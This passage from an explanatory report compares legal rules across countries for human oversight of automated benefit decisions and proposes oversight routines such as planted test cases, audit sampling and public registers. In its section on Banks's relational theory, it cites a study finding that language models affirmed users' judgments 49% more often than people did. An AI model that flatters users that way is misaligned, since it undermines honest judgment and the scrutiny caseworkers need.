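### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

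Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 with effect from February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling.

This test is more direct than the one in SCHUFA, because it depends on what the official contributed. But the consequences of failing are milder in Britain. In the EU, an agency that fails the test has broken the law unless an exception applies. In Britain, it can usually go ahead if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include many decisions on disability benefits. A separate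 law from 1998 lets a computer make social security decisions, as long as an official is responsible for the computer.

The 2025 Act doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power to require that reviewers see the evidence and have enough time to consider it, or to declare that a quick look at a score is enough.

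### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to specifying when a person must decide. It covers systems that make or support federal decisions and uses the four impact levels described earlier. Software may make the final decision alone at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV. At those higher levels, the department must also define the points in the process where people will be involved.

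The boundary between levels II and III therefore matters a great deal. Level II is for effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term, and level III for those that are difficult to reverse and ongoing. A department could put a stopped benefit at either level, depending on whether it counts only the money, which it can repay, or also the risk of eviction. The department fills in the questionnaire that determines the level, so it has some influence over how much oversight it will need. But it must publish the results, so outsiders can dispute its answers.

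The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board to federal departments, not an act of parliament. It covers employment insurance but not provincial welfare payments.

The United States also relies on memorandum M-25-21, an instruction the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to important services. As in the EU, this can apply even when a human oversees the decision. The memorandum presumes that systems used to decide on important federal benefits are high-impact.

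Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies must also give people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't itself give claimants a right to sue, and it doesn't govern state agencies such as the one that ran MiDAS.

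American claimants may get more help from much older constitutional rulings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles people on welfare to a hearing before the government stops their payments. It reasoned that they could otherwise be left with nothing to live on while they waited for one. Six years later the court decided that the government could stop disability insurance benefits without a full hearing first, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. These rulings apply to state agencies too, whatever technology they use.

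Australia has been slow to legislate in response to Robodebt. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules behind the automation. The commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted the proposals, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but no general law on automated decisions appears to be in force yet.

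A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, including decisions that a person completes after a program has done much of the work. This will help journalists and researchers more than claimants, because few people read privacy policies and a general statement in one doesn't explain why a particular person's benefit stopped.

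### The Doha Declaration on AI and corruption

No comparable law specifically covers AI in anti-corruption work, but countries have made a political commitment. On 19 December 2025, members of the UN Convention against Corruption adopted the Doha Declaration, which calls on states to use digital technologies, including AI, against corruption, according to the UN Information Service (2025). The UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the declaration's support for managing AI's risks through stronger regulation and human oversight. The EU had hoped for a more ambitious text, according to *The EU reaffirms its commitment to tackle corruption*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS).

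The declaration is a conference resolution and isn't legally binding, so a losing bidder can't use it to overturn a contract that software awarded without supervision. The Convention does bind its members, and it requires them to have an effective system of review and appeal for public procurement. A bidder would still normally have to rely on national law to challenge an award.

### A benefit stopped after two minutes

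Suppose that in 2025 a benefits agency introduced a fraud model trained on past investigations. The model gives a claimant a score of 93 out of 100. An official opens the file, sees the score and a note that bank deposits don't match declared income, and stops the benefit two minutes later. The deposits came from a relative repaying a loan. In its letter, the agency says only that the claimant's information "could not be verified".

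In each place, the claimant should first use the ordinary benefits appeal, because it is the most likely to restore the money. The additions made by the rules on automation differ from one place to another.

| | Must an official make the decision? | Where else can the claimant complain? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless an exception in Article 22 applies | Data protection authority or a court |
| UK | Not usually, but safeguards apply if human involvement wasn't meaningful | Data protection regulator or a court |
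| Canada, federal benefit | Yes, at impact levels III and IV | Federal Court, usually after other appeals |
| US, federal benefit | No general rule, but the agency must provide suitable oversight | Courts, usually after the agency's own appeals |
| Australia, federal benefit | No general rule | Commonwealth Ombudsman |

In the EU, the system fits the Commission's description of high-risk fraud software, but the agency doesn't have to comply with Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act yet. It has until August 2030 if it leaves the system's design unchanged. The agency must already support its staff's understanding of AI, but that wouldn't help this claimant much.

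The claimant's best argument in the EU is that the official drew strongly on the score, so the decision was in effect automated. The agency would then have to point to a law that authorised automated decisions and included proper safeguards. If it couldn't, the decision would be unlawful even if the claimant had committed fraud. If the official made a real contribution, Article 22 would not apply, but the claimant could still ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes in it corrected.

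Spending only two minutes on a file suggests that the review was empty but doesn't prove it, because some files contain an obvious answer, such as a signed admission. The official's other work would be useful evidence. Someone who spends two minutes on each file can review 210 in a seven-hour day, and can hardly have phoned many claimants. If the same official never decided against a high score, the agency would struggle to show that the reviews mattered.

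The claimant may find it hard to get this evidence. The logs that Article 26 will require are those the AI system generates. They may show when it produced the score, but not how long the official looked at the file. Separate case-management software could hold that information, but the agency might delete those records sooner. A British or European claimant can ask for their own data, but this wouldn't normally reveal how the official handled other people's cases. A regulator or court would have to request the records of those cases.

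Once the AI Act's duties apply, anyone who thinks the agency has broken them can complain to the national regulator, and bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can get documents through it. It is less clear whether two-minute reviews would themselves break the law. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers, which presumably includes enough time to read the file, but the Act sets no minimum review time. The Act also doesn't say that the regulator can restore a benefit.

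The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's right to an explanation, which covers decisions based on high-risk systems. But it did postpone the rules that define those systems, and existing systems are mostly outside the Act until their design changes or the 2030 deadline arrives. The claimant could ask for an explanation under the Act today, but would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

In Canada, the claimant could look up the system's impact level. At level II, the directive allows software to make the decision alone, so the official's short review would be more than it requires. At level III, an official had to make the final decision, and at least formally, one did. The claimant could argue that the official merely adopted the score, but the directive doesn't specify how much independent judgment the official must use.

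These rules on automation generally don't require the agency to keep paying while the claimant waits for an answer. In the United States, *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before their payments stopped. Elsewhere, whether payments continue depends on ordinary benefits law, and a claimant who eventually wins may have gone months without the money.

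## Which working arrangements keep officials answerable?

Officials are answerable for automated decisions when someone else can find out what they checked and make them correct mistakes. The most useful arrangements are a named official with the power to suspend the system, and regular tests that don't rely on reviewers' own verdicts. The evidence for each is uneven, and much of it comes from agencies that lacked the arrangement and failed.

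### A routine for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends granting or refusing claims, and caseworkers make the decisions. The office could divide the work of oversight like this:

| Task | Who does it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system or let it continue | A named senior official | A signed decision every quarter, with reasons |
| Review recommendations, up to a daily limit | Trained caseworkers | The evidence they saw and their reasons for agreeing or overriding |
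| Plant test cases with known errors | A quality team | The share of planted errors that caseworkers caught |
| Check random cases that raised no alert | An auditor | The sample, the findings and the corrections |
| Track overrides and successful appeals | An analyst | Quarterly figures for each team and software version |
| Secure logs and access from the supplier | Procurement staff, before signing | Contract terms |

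The quality team and the auditor shouldn't report to the manager whose staff they test, for the same reason that an agency shouldn't evaluate its own procurement software.

### Someone who can switch it off

A reviewer can reject one recommendation but usually can't stop the system from repeating the mistake. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. Amsterdam had such a person, the official who ended the Smart Check pilot, but Ofqual's advisers had no power to suspend the exam algorithm.

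An official should also have to sign off on keeping the system in use. In Michigan, an official who had to justify MiDAS every quarter would have had to explain why the agency's penalty fund was growing so fast.

The official also needs to know what the system should achieve. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI systems. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the systems met expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). The organisations had also ended 141 systems, including 82 that they thought had worked as well as expected or better. One reason was a lack of capacity to develop them further.

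In the United States, each federal agency must name a chief AI officer, whose duties include championing the agency's AI goals, according to the OECD. That officer may therefore hesitate to stop a flagship project. The head of the service that uses the system may be better placed to make that decision, since they hear the complaints and know how staff would manage without it. But the service head may depend on the savings, as Robodebt's managers did, so the auditor should also send the test results to someone outside the agency.

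### Enough time, and reasons someone can check

If a proper review takes 20 minutes, a caseworker can do 18 in six hours. If the system sends 25 cases a day and there is no limit, the caseworker will probably spend about 14 minutes on each, and the standard of review will fall without anyone having decided to lower it. A daily limit of 18 leaves seven cases unreviewed, and the manager has to deal with them, for example by adding staff or raising the alert threshold. Claimants' payments should continue while their cases wait.

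The main evidence for limiting reviewers' caseloads comes from places without a limit. In Poland, for example, overworked clerks overrode the jobseeker algorithm less than 1% of the time. There is no established figure for how many cases a reviewer can handle well, but an office could find its own by planting test cases and measuring the pace at which caseworkers start to miss more errors.

Caseworkers should record reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, so that agreeing isn't easier. A useful reason mentions something other than the system's output, such as "employer confirmed the dates by phone". If an auditor finds the same sentence in 50 files, caseworkers may not be reviewing each case properly. The Brazilian Defence Ministry's written reasons let outsiders find poorly justified rejections of ALICE alerts, which is good evidence that reasons help auditors,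 but not that they make reviewers more careful. Reasons lose much of their value if caseworkers let a language model write them.

Giving reasons for 5,750 alerts would take officials about 190 hours a year, at two minutes each. That seems reasonable for decisions that can leave people without money, but an office could skip the reasons for routine grants.

### Planting errors on purpose

People tend to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

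A benefits office could run similar tests with old cases. The quality team takes a claim that the office correctly granted, attaches the wage record of someone with a similar name and adds a recommendation to refuse. Caseworkers know that some cases are tests but not which ones. The software must keep the tests separate from real payments and letters, or the exercise could harm someone.

If caseworkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. Ten tests per person are too few to rank individuals, since the difference between six and nine catches can easily be luck. The team should also include correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The food aid experiment in Los Angeles used suggestions known to be right or wrong and showed that caseworkers also rejected good advice.

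Planted cases measure only the errors the quality team thinks of. A team that shares the designers' assumptions won't plant the errors that follow from those assumptions.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers often already have figures on overrides, but these may be a poor measure of how well the system works. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override ten.

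| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 90 | 20 |

All three offices have an override rate of 1%. Office A's caseworkers caught every error, while Office B's missed nine in ten. Office C's caseworkers overrode ten correct recommendations and accepted all the wrong ones, so their final decisions contained more errors than the recommendations did. Telling the offices apart requires checking the decisions themselves or testing caseworkers on cases with known errors.

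Changes in the override rate are more informative. If overrides fall from 8% to 1% in the month after managers introduce a speed target, someone should ask the caseworkers why. The analyst should also record what later happened to each override, such as whether an auditor or tribunal agreed with it.

Agencies also need to look for patterns in successful appeals. The Australian department lost about 29 tribunal cases over income averaging and corrected them one by one. Grouping those decisions by reason would have made the fault hard to miss. An agency could commit in advance to looking for everyone else in the same position once, say, five appeals succeed on the same ground. However, a low number of appeals does not show that decisions are sound, since most people in Michigan with a wrongful fraud finding never appealed.

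### How many cases must an auditor check?

Appeals and reviews of alerts don't reveal the bad cases that raised no alert, so an auditor has to check a random sample of unflagged cases. The sample size needed depends on how rare the errors are.

Suppose 1% of cases are wrong. The chance that a random case is correct is 0.99, and the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error needs that second figure to be no more than 0.05:

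0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.07.

The auditor must check 299 cases. The same formula gives these figures for other error rates:

| Share of cases that are wrong | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the earlier example of a benefits agency, about one in 470 unflagged claims was fraudulent, so the auditor would need about 1,400.

If the auditor finds no errors in 299 cases, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. In an agency with 100,000 such cases, there could still be almost 1,000 errors. If 1% are wrong, the auditor will find about three, which is enough to show there is a problem but too few to show whether it affects one group more than another.

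The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who recognises only four in five needs 373 cases. The sample must also be random, because an auditor who picks files that look odd learns little about the rest. *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2024), by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has a chapter on systems that profile and select people.

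### What to put in the contract

An agency can't audit records that its supplier won't hand over. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) lists limited opportunities for audit and unclear ownership in AI supply chains among the reasons organisations struggle to control the risks of their models. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) also warned that algorithms, and therefore their developers, increasingly determine how public agencies use the discretion the law leaves them.

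AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to write their oversight requirements into procurement documents, and to set out how staff can override a system and whom they should alert. This is advice rather than evidence that such terms work. But an agency has most bargaining power before it signs, so it makes sense to ask then for:

- logs in a format the agency can read without the supplier, for as long as people can appeal
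- notice of every change to the model, with time to rerun the planted cases
- access for auditors, ombudsmen and courts, even to material that the supplier considers secret
- the right to suspend the system without a penalty, and to keep the records after the contract ends.

These terms should also bind any company that takes over the supplier. De Troya and colleagues note that another firm has since bought the contractor that developed Avola, the Dutch welfare program.

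### Oversight as a set of relationships

The routine described so far treats oversight as a series of tasks, but Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that its quality depends more on human relationships than researchers and the AI Act usually recognise. On this theory, professionals build and maintain expertise by working with others, so an official who reviews a system's output alone will gradually become worse at it.

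Banks discusses how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers and to the people affected. A confident risk score or well-written summary can make a caseworker less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A study that Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that did this. Someone used to such agreement may find it harder to accept a colleague's criticism. Developers need to watch how caseworkers work, and caseworkers can help developers correct data and monitor the model.

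The list isn't meant to be complete, and the Polish job centres that discouraged overrides show that managers belong on it. The Brazilian reviewers kept rejecting the same hospital alert, apparently without telling the specialists who could fix the test. That also fits the theory better than the idea that reviewers simply need more training.

But Banks's essay presents an argument and other people's research, and doesn't test whether better relationships lead to fewer wrong decisions. Colleagues can share a prejudice, and talking to each other may strengthen it. An auditor who gets on too well with the team may also go easy on it. The theory is most useful where it leads to something an agency can check. For example, caseworkers could discuss a few disputed recommendations every week with a developer and, once a month, with an advice worker who represents claimants. The agency could then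 count the faults they reported and measure how long the supplier took to fix them.

### What public registers leave out

Outsiders can't question a system they don't know exists. Helsinki's public AI register describes the systems the city uses, their purposes and the officials responsible for them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). Its entries include chatbots for parking and rental housing and a virtual library assistant. In October 2026 the city also announced that its services must tell people when AI affects the service they receive or the handling of their case. The register and this rule help residents know whom to ask, but without a count of all the AI systems in use, residents can't tell what is missing from the register.

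The Dutch government's national register is much larger and still far from complete. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025, according to a government letter published that year in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 1,450 entries and 513 participating organisations as of 5 June 2026.

How complete the register is depends on what one counts. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 5% of the 433 AI systems it had asked about were in the register. The Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that agencies had published only 2% of government algorithms with a real impact on people. If 675 entries were 2% of the total, there would be nearly 34,000 such algorithms, and the register would still cover less than 5% of them today. That estimate is rough because nobody has a full list.

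Coverage is also uneven. Amsterdam has published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Alkmaar have joined the register but published none. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens blames the lack of a firm legal duty to register and wants the government to introduce one quickly for public bodies. It also says that incidents often stay hidden, so even a complete list of systems would leave out much of what an outsider needs to know.

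In Britain, central departments and other national public bodies that deal directly with the public must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that falls within the rules. The Open Government Partnership counted 59 systems and observed that the mandate alone hadn't brought quick compliance. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports a later total of 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* reports 136 from 73 public bodies.

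The British government says it met its promise to publish records for every tool that departments had identified by March 2025, but this doesn't cover tools they missed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that there is no central tally of every AI tool in use. The minister also said that a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool. This is a sensible way to enforce the rule, but it has little effect on tools that need no new money.

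Even a full register entry may not help the person affected. De Troya and colleagues report that the Rotterdam Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it wasn't clear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Their own workshops on a Dutch city's register revealed risks that participants could not have seen from the register alone, such as a system that gets worse over time or a wrong decision that a claimant cannot contest. But they also cite research suggesting that keeping a register makes agencies more disciplined, because staff have to list their systems and think about the risks before filling in the form.

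Registers are probably most useful to journalists, ombudsmen and campaign groups, who know which follow-up questions to ask. To help them, each entry should give the date and result of the last audit and the name of the official who can suspend the system.

### Auditors, ombudsmen and courts

The Netherlands Court of Audit pointed out that government organisations have an incentive to call their own systems low-risk, because they then have fewer requirements to meet. It called for some form of outside control. A parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen quotes the court's finding that organisations had made no risk assessment for a third of the systems they reported as high-risk.

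That audit relied on what organisations said about themselves. Auditors learn more when they can examine the system itself. In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Auditors examined a model that the city used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It warned that some of the data, such as language skills, could lead to biased results. The city suspended the model that year. The auditors couldn't order the suspension, but they had access to the model and could make their findings public, and the city had the power to act.

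Ombudsmen can open an investigation after a single complaint. In the Netherlands, the city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and de Troya and colleagues explain that the municipality has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. This gives an ombudsman better access than a campaign group has, but an agency can still ignore the recommendations, as the Dutch tax authority did for years. In Australia, a senior official misled the Ombudsman investigating Robodebt. Ombudsmen should therefore be able to get an agency's logs and legal advice directly, rather than depend on its summaries.

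A court can force an agency to stop using a system. Campaign groups sued the Dutch government on behalf of people affected by SyRI, which combined government records to look for possible benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked, and the government stopped using it. But a court acts only when someone sues, and the people a system harms are often the least able to sue.

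### The UN's toolbox for cities

On 4 November 2026, two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UN-Habitat, published a toolbox for cities that use AI. *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (IT-Online, 2026) lists its four main rules: cities should start from the problem rather than the technology, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, apply stronger safeguards where more is at stake, and accept that deciding against an AI system can be the responsible choice.

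The toolbox sorts uses by risk on a traffic-light scale. Transcription needs only light safeguards, while welfare decisions need independent review and consultation with the people affected. Reviewers need enough understanding to question the system, time to do so and authority to decide differently, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, and complaints should reach someone who can act on them. ITU says the report also contains practical templates and an eight-step cycle for carrying out a project. A companion guide sets out four tiers of risk and 18 areas of good practice for AI agents.

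Much of this guidance agrees with the evidence from failed systems, especially its emphasis on authority and on the choice not to use AI. But a city can follow it on paper without catching any more errors, and would still have to choose its own caseload limit and sample size. It is too early to say whether the toolbox works. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and U4SSC, the UN initiative behind the toolbox, invites others to try it in 2027 (*Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*). The pilots would be more informative if the cities measured wrong decisions before and after adopting it.

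### Can a small agency afford this?

Small agencies spend more time on checks per decision than large ones. At half an hour per case, checking 299 cases takes about 150 hours, whether the agency decides 100,000 cases or a million. A town that decides 1,000 cases a year, ten of them wrongly, would need to check about 260, which takes 130 hours. That is nearly eight minutes for every decision the town makes, compared with about five seconds for an agency that decides 100,000 cases.

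Many places also lack the basic rules and resources for oversight. According to UN-Habitat's *International guidelines on people centred smart cities* (2025), only 36% of cities worldwide have ethical guidelines for AI and 20% have data protection regulations, and local governments are often short of skills and money. Smaller organisations lag behind even in the Netherlands, where the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) says they have too little capacity to organise both the use of the technology and control over it.

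Towns that run the same software version could share an auditor and a sample. This would find faults in the software cheaply, but it could miss a single office whose caseworkers approve everything. A town could also check 59 cases and accept that it will reliably notice only error rates of 5% or more. The OECD suggests that governments phase in safeguards according to their capacity, which is reasonable as long as they phase in risky systems at the same pace.

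Naming a responsible official and listing the systems in use cost very little, so a poor city can begin with those steps and with uses whose errors are easy to see. In South Africa, eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, used software to map more than 1.5 million building footprints from aerial and satellite images, cutting the work from months to about 72 hours. A planner can check a mapped roof against the image in seconds, but finding a wrongly refused benefit takes far longer. A city that can't afford to look for such errors shouldn't let software recommend refusals.
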